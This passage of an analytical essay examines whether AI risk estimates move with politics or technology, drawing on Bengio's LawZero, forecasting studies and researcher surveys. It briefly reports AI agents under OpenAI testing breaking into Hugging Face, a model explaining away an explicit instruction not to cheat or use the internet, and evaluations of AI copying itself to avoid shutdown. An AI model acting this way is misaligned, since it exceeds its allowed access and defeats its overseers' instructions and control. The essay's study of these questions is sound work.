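LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions about the world without having goals of its own. Companies could use it to check more independent agents. Three years earlier Bengio had no idea how to solve the problem, but he now said he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. By April 2026, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he believed that the same predictor could become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be that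 reliable in practice. They also think frontier models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late.

Bengio's reasons are therefore technical, but he gave no new probability. He had called even a 1 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, in remarks that Fortune reported in October 2025, but that is a judgment about how much risk to accept. Even if he is right that safe AI is possible, companies may not build it. Bengio said they were investing heavily in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". He also thought that people could misuse even a safe system for political ends, and LawZero appointed a board partly to prevent that. He had a reason to think better policy could succeed, but had found little sign that governments or companies would adopt it.

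### The agent incidents of 2026

Most of the people discussed so far can say whether technology or politics changed their minds. This became harder after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an organization focused on AI safety. The writer's p(doom) had been 5 to 15 percent, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", with little real belief that anything extreme would happen. The writer now thinks a serious loss of control will happen unless society responds. The post gives no new number, but the writer thinks something will probably push the world off this path, which suggests an estimate below 50 percent.

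Much of the post concerns the behavior of AI models. The writer was especially struck by a model that had explained away an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. The writer was also alarmed that OpenAI seemed to disclose things only when outsiders forced it to. The writer had assumed that politicians would crack down on the companies once the danger became real. The writer welcomed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence and still expects a crackdown, but now fears that it could come far too late.

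Smith had argued in March that incidents of this kind should reduce worry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, partly agreed. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he said such warning shots had made him more hopeful that American AI companies would coordinate, but he didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race.

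The next day Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10 percent. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes his reason for concern, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic, and later added that the risk from today's models is low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported. He didn't compare the figure with an earlier one, so it isn't a revision. The lack of a plan also wasn't new that September, and he may have held the same view for years.

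| Person | Estimate or change | Main stated reason | Part played by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | About 1% (recalled) to about 10%, for collapse or extinction | Capable agents that stay obedient | Expected to act only after a smaller disaster |
| Forum author | 3.38% (at first 2.76%) to 17.42% | New way of combining estimates | Their attention helps, and their silence no longer reassures him |
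| Caplan | Higher, no figures | Faster progress than he expected | None |
| Writer of *My AI Vibes are Shifting* | About 5% to about 1% | Mixed, including later dates for advanced AI | More time to regulate; blocked moratorium |
| Alexander | About 33% to 20%, perhaps for different outcomes | None for the change; alignment for the 20% | Possible pause worth a few points, lost in rounding |
| Bengio | More optimistic, no figures | Research at LawZero | Needed to prevent misuse |
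| Writer on the Hugging Face agents | 5–15% to an unstated higher figure | Behavior of agents and companies | May respond too slowly |
| Hubinger | Over 10% within a decade, no earlier figure | No plan for aligning superintelligence | None mentioned |

### Why the autumn cannot separate the causes

The technical and political news came at almost the same time. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, and his post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. By then Sanders had proposed his ban and was arranging a briefing for senators. That weekend Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and a slower pace of development. According to GZERO Media, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly backed him and President Trump immediately rejected the idea. The White House Accord followed before the end of the month. Someone who gave one estimate in June and another in October had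 seen all these events and the Hugging Face breach.

Better dates wouldn't solve the problem, because the incidents caused much of the political news. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, seems to have prompted the June order on model review. Company conduct is just as hard to classify. A company that hides an accident gives a forecaster a reason to doubt its safety work, and also shows her how little the law requires companies to disclose.

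A single incident can also give a forecaster reasons both to raise her estimate and to lower it. In the earlier worked example, the forecaster starts at 24.8 percent, with a 30 percent chance of effective policy and a 40 percent risk without it. Suppose that after a breach she raises the risk without effective policy to 45 percent. If she also raises the chance of effective policy to 50 percent, her estimate falls to 22 percent. If she raises that chance only to 35 percent, her estimate rises to 26.2 percent. At 40 percent, her estimate stays at 24.8 percent, even though she has changed her view of both the technology and the government.

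A forecaster could separate the two causes only by publishing the parts of her estimate before and after the incident, or by saying beforehand how much she would revise it under each likely political response. The post on the Hugging Face agents gives neither a new total nor its parts, and Hubinger published only a single total.

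## Forecasting studies that ask how policy or faster progress would change the risk

Few people who publish a p(doom) say beforehand how much a particular event would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has asked people to do this in several studies since 2022. The studies had few participants, and most of the questions concerned technology. But the answers can be used to compare the effects people expect from politics with those they expect from technical progress, which is hard to do with the revisions public figures make to their own estimates.

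### The conditional trees study

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction. Their project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and began with hour-long interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

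Each interviewee first gave an all-things-considered starting estimate of the risk. According to the interviewers' guide, people often give the risk "if we do nothing from this point on" instead, and interviewers should not accept that. The interviewee then named an event, at least 10 percent likely, that would change the estimate a lot. Supposing that event had happened, the interviewee named another for a later date, and then a third. The usual dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers call the resulting chain of events and probabilities a conditional tree. They offered $1,000 for the best questions.

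Fifteen of the 21 experts named signs of whether AI was aligned, and ten named concrete harms, such as deaths or financial damage. The team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most with exact criteria for a yes or no answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers chose 11 of the questions based on these forecasts and on rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, and added two from public forecasting sites. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, while 11 experts, most of them too busy for the full survey, answered three or six each. A later survey gave the superforecasters ten more questions, eight of them from forecasting sites.

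The experts put the chance of extinction at about 17 percent on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25 percent. The researchers chose experts who were worried and superforecasters who weren't, so the gap doesn't show that expertise makes people worry.

### How value of information works

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, a measure of how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change her estimate. It depends both on how likely the event is and on how far her estimate would move. If U is extinction and c is the event, the formula is:

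VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no question it is:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The most valuable possible question is one whose answer would reveal whether extinction was going to happen. Its value is −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U)), where P(U) is the forecaster's starting probability of extinction. The researchers report each question's value as a percentage of this maximum, because someone who starts at 0.1 percent has much less to learn than someone who starts at 20 percent.

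One superforecaster's answers show how the formula works. This person put the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent, but would raise it to 10 percent if, by 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their bank accounts, elections, the internet or free movement. They thought this 0.5 percent likely. To be consistent, they must lower their extinction estimate to about 0.05 percent if it doesn't happen. The value of information is therefore 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1 percent is 0.0079, so the question scores 25 percent.

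Such an unlikely event scores so highly because this person places half of their probability of extinction in worlds where it happens (0.005 × 0.1 is 0.05 percent). No other superforecaster gave a similar answer, and this answer is the main reason the question ranked first among those for 2030. The same person's quick forecast, about two months earlier, had given the question a score of only 1.8 percent.

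### Governance questions against technical ones

The table gives the average scores for the questions that bear most on the comparison, as percentages of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the global response does little to prevent a repeat (2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting or movement (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
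| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| A leading company's AI deceives people, with costly results (2030) | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard, and politicians pay little attention to safety (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned, human-level general AI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| The US and China both spend heavily on AI and cooperate little, or many private companies compete (2030) | 0.26% | 0.37% |
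| Charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises sharply (2050) | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| AI equals graduate students in a broad exam (2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Any US government limits the computing power available to companies or people (2050) | 0.13% | Not asked |

Questions about politics alone ranked low with both groups. Learning that there was an AI race would leave the average superforecaster's estimate unchanged and raise the average expert's by about a tenth. The only question about a legal restriction on AI development concerned the limit on computing power, and it ranked 17th of the 23 that the superforecasters rated.

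Questions about politics scored well only when they also included something else. The superforecasters' top question includes both a failed global response and a million deaths, and the deaths alone would alarm almost anyone. The experts' second-best question combines political neglect with evidence that alignment is hard. If the answer were yes, their estimates would rise by a factor of 4.2 on average, more than for any other question they answered, but we can't tell how much of that increase comes from the politics.

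The political part of that question is also a poor test of effective policy. It compares how often members of Congress mention AI safety or alignment with how often they mentioned the pandemic in 2021. Congress could pass a strong AI law with much less discussion than that, and even constant discussion might not lead to a law.

Effective policy could therefore matter a great deal despite the low scores. In the earlier worked example, the forecaster starts with a risk estimate of 24.8 percent and gives effective policy a 30 percent chance. If she learned for certain whether such policy would exist, her estimate would fall to 8 percent if it would and rise to 32 percent if it wouldn't. By the formula above, that knowledge is worth 6.7 percent of the maximum, more than either group gave to any question about 2030. The example's numbers are invented, but they suggest that the survey's political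 questions scored badly partly because their answers would be weak evidence of whether policy would work.

The experts expected to learn little from any news by 2030, political or technical. Their average score was 0.63 percent for questions about 2030 and 5.9 percent for questions about 2050 to 2070, a statistically significant difference. A question with two equally likely answers would score about 0.63 percent if one answer raised a 17 percent estimate by three points and the other lowered it by three. By these experts' standards, policy news that lowered someone's estimate by five points in a few months, as the events of 2023 did for one forum commenter, would be unusually informative.

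The exact ranking deserves little weight. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, and the superforecasters' quick scores for the 2030 questions barely correlated with their slower ones (0.03). Many participants also struggled to give consistent probabilities. For example, someone who puts extinction at 1 percent can't also say that an event is 30 percent likely and would raise the figure to 5 percent, because those two numbers alone imply a risk of at least 1.5 percent. The survey software prompted people to correct such answers.

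A follow-up survey provides a little evidence on whether the government response of 2023 lowered estimates of the risk. Seven of the superforecasters gave estimates in July 2023, before the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order, and again between February and May 2024. Two had raised theirs about fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and from 1 to 4.2 percent, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two increases may reflect the events of those months or the exercise itself, which made people think through 16 combinations of warning signs.

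### Expectations of society's response

Skeptics and worried experts also disagree about how well governments and other institutions would handle dangerous AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people from each side for eight weeks of reading, debate and video calls in April and May 2023. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

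One of the four main long-term disagreements was how adequately society would respond to advanced AI. The others were how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, and whether killing every human would remain difficult. However, among the best questions for narrowing the gap between opponents' forecasts by 2030 was a technical one, whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

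Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. Their revisions all count as documented, though the researchers kept their names secret.

One participant went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a change in public opinion had made it more likely that people would slow or stop AI research. Another went from 25 to 20 percent because important people were taking the risk more seriously than the participant had expected, though those expectations were already fairly high. Both were responding mainly to the attention the risk was getting. Neither can have had Biden's order or the Bletchley summit in mind, because the project ended on May 31, five months before them.

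The third participant went from 21 to 18 percent after thinking more about regulation, which they had hardly factored into their original estimate. They now thought it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. This revision mostly corrected an omission, since someone who had considered regulation from the start might have said 18 percent in April and kept that estimate in May.

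### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. This is less severe than most definitions of p(doom), since humanity could recover.

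The participants answered for two versions of the future. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Because the two columns differ in technology rather than policy, the fivefold difference by 2100 doesn't measure the effect of a law or treaty. It does give a rough idea of what a policy could achieve by slowing AI down. If a new policy moved ten percentage points of probability from the rapid future to the slow one, a forecaster who accepts both figures for 2100 would lower her estimate by 0.8 percentage points.

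It is unclear how likely the experts think the rapid scenario is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. The institute first presented this figure as an ordinary probability, then changed the wording after readers objected. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario could give the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will. Using the figure to combine the two columns into an overall estimate would therefore be a mistake.

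The figures in both columns still depend on how each expert expected governments to behave. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. If the experts assumed that governments would respond more forcefully to faster progress, the gap between 2 and 10 percent understates how much faster progress alone would raise the risk.

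The survey also asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030. Experts who expected a restriction early thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed dangerous abilities had arrived, and they pointed to new enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. Those who expected one late thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, or that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

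Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls didn't count as a restriction under the survey's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

In the 2026 survey, many experts gave government action about a 50 percent chance, just before an administration known for opposing regulation took a major step. Forecasters who gave a restriction that chance should already have included about half of its effect in their estimates.

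### Adding safeguards

Two other studies come closer to measuring the effect of policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They then repeated the estimate assuming several levels of AI ability, with or without safeguards.

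| Situation | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk. The safeguards remove 0.85 points, about nine tenths of that increase, and so reduce the total risk by 68 percent. The earlier worked example assumed that effective policy cuts the risk from dangerous AI by 75 percent, which is close to what these experts expect for this one danger.

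Only part of this package is government policy. That part is a legal requirement in major economies for companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. The other part is to keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which companies could do without a law. The 0.4 percent figure is conditional on both parts being in place. The experts did not estimate how likely governments and companies are to adopt them, so in the formula for p(doom) they estimated the gap between r0 and r1 but not q.

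Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. By their own answers, that result alone should have raised their estimate of the annual risk up to fivefold. A law requiring safeguards would have to be very effective to offset that increase, though the experts seem to think such safeguards exist.

The second study used a much larger panel and a looser definition of catastrophe. Researchers at MIT questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026, according to the Australian trade publication IDM. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

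The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 stayed above 5 percent even with mitigations.

The fall from 18 to five counts the risks that crossed the 10 percent line, regardless of how far each one fell. It would include a risk that dropped from 11 to 9 percent but not one that dropped from 40 to 12 percent. The size of the effect is clearer from the six risks that started at 10 percent or lower. All six stayed above 5 percent, so mitigations removed less than half of each. That is a smaller effect than in the biological study, perhaps because the biological safeguards targeted one well-understood route to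 disaster, while the MIT panel considered problems as broad as unemployment.

The MIT results can't show how much of the improvement would come from governments, since the experts held AI developers, as well as governments, regulators and standards bodies, mainly responsible for reducing the risks. The results also can't be converted into a p(doom), because a $100 billion loss wouldn't threaten humanity's survival.

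Taken at face value, the studies show a larger effect from technology than from policy, though not by a wide margin. More capable AI multiplies the risk by about four or five in both the panel survey and the biological study. Well-designed safeguards then cut the biological risk to about a third of that higher level. The political questions in the conditional trees study seem to matter far less, but most of them concern general conditions such as an AI race, and a forecaster can be unsure whether these raise or lower the risk. Forecasters seem to expect specific, effective safeguards to change the risk far more than political news in general.

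### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

All these figures are estimates of how likely a catastrophe is if a given event happens. Someone choosing a policy wants to know how much the policy would change the risk. Astral Codex Ten explains the difference with an election. A forecaster in 2025 could think a bad economy in 2027 was more likely if Democrats won in 2026, without thinking that electing Democrats harms the economy, because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues.

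AI regulation has the same problem, because governments are more likely to regulate when AI has already frightened them. In this invented example, regulation halves the risk in every kind of world:

| | AI proves frightening | AI proves mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of world | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that governments regulate | 60% | 10% |
| Risk with regulation | 20% | 2% |
| Risk without regulation | 40% | 4% |

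The average risk is 16.4 percent in worlds with regulation and 12.2 percent in worlds without it, because most of the regulated worlds are frightening ones. A forecaster who answered a survey correctly would therefore say that regulation goes with higher risk. But regulation lowers the risk, which would be 9.2 percent if governments regulated in every world and 18.4 percent if they regulated in none.

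Her response to a new law should therefore depend on what she already knows. Her initial estimate is 13.5 percent. If she hears only that governments have regulated AI, she should raise it to 16.4 percent, because they have probably seen something alarming. If she has already learned that AI is frightening, her estimate is 28 percent, and she should lower it to 20 percent when she hears about the law.

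Anyone could try GPT-4 in 2023, so forecasters learned more about governments than about the technology from the official reaction, and it made sense for some of them to lower their estimates of the risk. The order on voluntary model review that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the export controls, is harder to interpret. It seems to have been a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which only a limited group of companies could use, so an outsider could reasonably take the order as a sign that the model was more dangerous than it had seemed.

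This confusion affects the studies to different degrees. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events in their trees to cause extinction, or ask the experts whether they would. The superforecasters' estimates would fall by a fifth on average if no aligned, human-level AI existed by 2070. The researchers suspect that the superforecasters were imagining a world with no human-level AI, aligned or not, so the result doesn't show that blocking alignment research would make people safer. The low score for limits on computing power could have a similar explanation. A limit might reduce the risk but also be a sign that AI had become alarming, and the two effects on the estimates would partly cancel out.

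Even the comparison of slow and rapid progress is partly political. Progress might be slow because governments restrained it, and a government able to do that may also be good at preventing disasters. The biological study has less of this problem, since the experts first assumed a certain level of AI ability and then added the safeguards. They could still have imagined that a world with strict DNA screening would also be more careful in other ways.

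Forecasters could get closer to a causal answer by holding more of these background facts constant. Ten yes-or-no facts would require 1,024 forecasts, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already tries something like this, although no study has tested how well it works. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

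The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the decision's true effect with the forecasts. The results may show whether AI forecasters can distinguish the effect of a decision from the effect of the circumstances that led to it. It will be harder to know whether they can do the same for AI policies, because nobody can replay the years since 2023 without Biden's executive order.

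## Repeated surveys and published risk clocks

A simpler way to look for the effect of politics is to ask the same kind of people the same question before and after a political event. Respondents then don't have to remember an earlier estimate or explain their current one. But a group's figure can also change because different people answered.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has the longest record. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Almost all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are identical to those in the two earlier rounds.

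### A median that doubled

The main question is how likely future advances in AI are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no deadline or policy condition, so a careful respondent would give an all-things-considered estimate.

| Survey | Researchers | Median | Political events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 5% | |
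| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | Extinction statement |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Biden's order, Bletchley summit, safety institutes, EU AI Act, Trump's election |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round. Nearly all the answers must have come in before President Biden signed his executive order on October 30, so the round reflects the public alarm of 2023 but almost none of the government action. The results of the December 2024 round came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them in detail.

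The median doubled between the last two rounds, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. If the government response of 2023 had reassured researchers and nothing else had changed, the median should have fallen.

Trump's victory makes this result harder to interpret. The December 2024 round came a month after the election and a month before he revoked Biden's order, so it can't show how researchers reacted to the revocation. At most, it reflects some researchers' expectation that he would revoke it. In the earlier worked example, an election that cuts the chance of effective policy from 30 to 10 percent raises the estimate by about a fifth. The mean rose by only about an eighth, so the election could explain the whole rise. But that would require most AI researchers to follow American politics closely and connect it with human extinction, which seems unlikely. OpenAI had also released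 its first reasoning model that September, which may have contributed to the rise.

Expected dates for advanced AI don't explain the pattern well either. Portfolio gives the year by which researchers saw a 50 percent chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That year went from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and then to 2042. The risk estimate did not change when the date moved 12 years earlier, but it doubled when the date moved another five. Perhaps the political attention of 2023 offset the alarm at faster progress, or faster progress may have had little effect because the question about risk has no deadline.

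### How much the doubling means

The median exaggerates the change because many people give round answers such as 5 or 10 percent. Suppose 49 of 100 researchers say 10 percent or more and the other 51 say 5 percent or less, so the median is 5. If two of them move from 5 to 10, the median doubles, while the mean rises by only a tenth of a point. Something like this may have happened in December 2024, when 51 percent of respondents across all three versions of the question gave at least 10 percent.

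In 2023 some researchers answered a narrower question, about catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so its probability should be lower, but the median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question. The change in wording therefore made as large a difference as the 14 months between the two surveys.

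The rise in the mean is harder to dismiss but may still be due to chance. Suppose the answers had a standard deviation of about 23 points in both years, and half of the 1,489 people who answered any version in 2024 got the main one. Both assumptions are guesses, but under them chance alone would produce a gap of 2.1 points or more about one time in twenty. Researchers also disagree with each other by far more than the mean rose. The middle half of the answers that Hanania cites from December 2024 range from 1 to 25 percent.

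The respondents may also have differed from one survey to the next. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It sent 19,874 emails and received 2,052 replies, or about 10 percent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in those venues. If that trend continues, each new sample will include fewer people who build the most advanced models, and the average answer could change for that reason alone.

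Many respondents may not have had a settled estimate to revise. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone who rarely thinks about extinction probably comes up with an estimate when the survey arrives, and may not have considered how Biden's order affected it.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay its authors reposted in 2026, argues that no validated method produces such numbers. Like other criticisms of p(doom), this is a stronger objection to the 10 percent figure itself than to looking for changes in it.

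### Surveys after the rollback

The December 2024 figures are easy to misread because they were published late. They appeared two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Czech site SMARTmania set them beside new interviews with current and former AI company staff in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The article gives the survey's date, but a hurried reader could take the 10 percent median for a reaction to the summer's events or to Trump's policies, although respondents answered before both, 21 months before the figures appeared.

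From October 1 to 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 percent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Compared with the 51 percent of December 2024, concern appears to have fallen while US policy turned toward acceleration.

The difference between the Cybernews and AI Impacts results doesn't measure the effect of any single political event. Cybernews surveyed 103 people, so the margin of error on a share near 43 percent is about ten points either way, even if Cybernews chose them at random. The two surveys' questions also differ in outcome and deadline. And the Cybernews fieldwork began two days after the White House Accord, when respondents had also seen the repeal of Biden's order, the agent incidents and the new promises from companies.

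The two surveys also asked about the pace of development. In December 2024, 34 percent of researchers preferred slower progress and 34 percent preferred faster. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt. The questions differ here too, and a researcher can come to favor a slowdown without changing her estimate of the risk, for instance because she now thinks a slowdown is possible.

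A self-selected group can answer almost the same question very differently from other survey respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5 percent and the median fell in the 40 to 60 percent band. The question included the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which may have led some of them to leave out any government response, but most of the gap with the AI Impacts survey probably comes from who chose to attend. Someone comparing a 2023 survey of conference authors with a 2026 survey of worried volunteers would find a very large rise and could attribute it to whatever had happened in between.

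Public debate is also a poor substitute for data. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that people who predict disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. Yet researchers' median estimate was higher near the start of that period than in 2023, when the warnings were front-page news.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus should be better suited to this problem than an annual survey, because forecasters can change their answers on any day. But the only evidence of how its forecasts responded to the government response of 2023 is one user's brief look at a few graphs, which showed no obvious fall. There is even less evidence for the reversal of 2025.

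One commenter suggested that forecasters had already accounted for a government response, which would explain why their estimates stayed flat in 2023. The flat estimates can't confirm this, because forecasters who thought the summit was useless would also have left theirs unchanged. The two explanations imply different results for 2025. Forecasters who had counted on helpful policy should have raised their estimates when they saw the new administration abandoning it, unless they had expected that too, while those who never expected the policy to help would have had no reason to revise theirs.

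The site's figures also differ by more than policy could plausibly change them. At one point, forecasters on the busiest question put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 0.3 percent. A separate series of questions implied a 12 percent chance that the population would fall by more than 95 percent by the same date, or about 4 percent under Metaculus's own weighting of the forecasters. These are different outcomes, but the figures are consistent only if nearly all disasters that kill more than 95 percent of humanity would leave survivors until 2100, which is hard to believe.

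Forecasters have little reason to take care with such questions, because they earn nothing for predicting extinction correctly. Some have joked about betting low because no one would be left to keep score. One forecaster thought one of their comments had arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10 percent. In the earlier worked example, a shift of that size requires a ten-point change in the chance of effective policy.

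Newcomers' forecasts can also hide a change of mind among existing forecasters, so a useful record would include only people who made forecasts both before and after the event.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could have provided such a record. It ran from June to October 2022, so its forecasts offer a baseline from just before ChatGPT appeared and governments responded. The organizers asked superforecasters and experts on various dangers to make forecasts, debate them in teams and forecast again.

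In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid for arguments that persuaded others.

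If months of argument with money at stake barely changed these estimates, news of a summit might not change them either. But the format may partly explain why the arguments had so little effect. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and kept wanting to set up calls. A government crackdown on AI companies might change the minds of people who weren't persuaded by a stranger's hasty note.

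People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that a p(doom) partly reflects a general view of how fragile civilization is, which a law about AI should hardly change.

Dropouts could distort the results of asking the same people again. During the tournament, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Suppose half of 100 experts put the risk at 10 percent and the other half at 1 percent, for an average of 5.5 percent. If 40 of the less worried and 11 of the more worried leave, the average among those who remain is 8.2 percent, though nobody has changed a forecast. The less worried might well lose interest sooner, and then the average would rise over repeated rounds whatever governments did.

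As in the AI Impacts series, estimates in the institute's follow-up with seven superforecasters did not fall after the government response of 2023. The follow-up ended well before Trump's election, unlike the December 2024 survey.

The institute's expert panel could provide better evidence in future. Its 2026 survey closed a month before the Hugging Face breach. Asking the same experts the catastrophe question again would show how much their views changed in the second half of the year, but not whether they were responding to what the agents did or to political events in Washington.

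### Forecasts by AI systems

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI systems instead of human forecasters to estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters. These range from disasters that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds to one that kills a tenth of the world's population. Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, described it in September 2026 as a new project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous.

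Harford gives the largest a probability of less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. The systems estimate an 8.5 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. These figures are lower than many p(doom) estimates, but they are for a milder outcome, in which nine tenths of humanity would survive, and for deadlines much earlier than 2100.

The project started too late to record a reaction to either the government response of 2023 or the rollback of 2025. Harford reports only one set of readings, which can't show a reaction to any event. The first good chance to look for one will be the White House Accord's deadline for hiring auditors, at the end of December 2026.

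This design avoids some of the problems with human panels, because a program doesn't drop out and can be asked the same question every day. Its operators can also check its forecasts of smaller disasters, some of which may happen, before anyone relies on its forecasts of larger ones. However, replacing the model with a newer one could change the forecast overnight without any news. To separate the effect of the new model from the effect of news, the operators would have to run the old and new models side by side for a while, or give both the same news from before the switch. Even then, the series would show how AI systems' forecasts respond to policy, and researchers' forecasts might respond quite differently.

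### Why the clocks are not evidence

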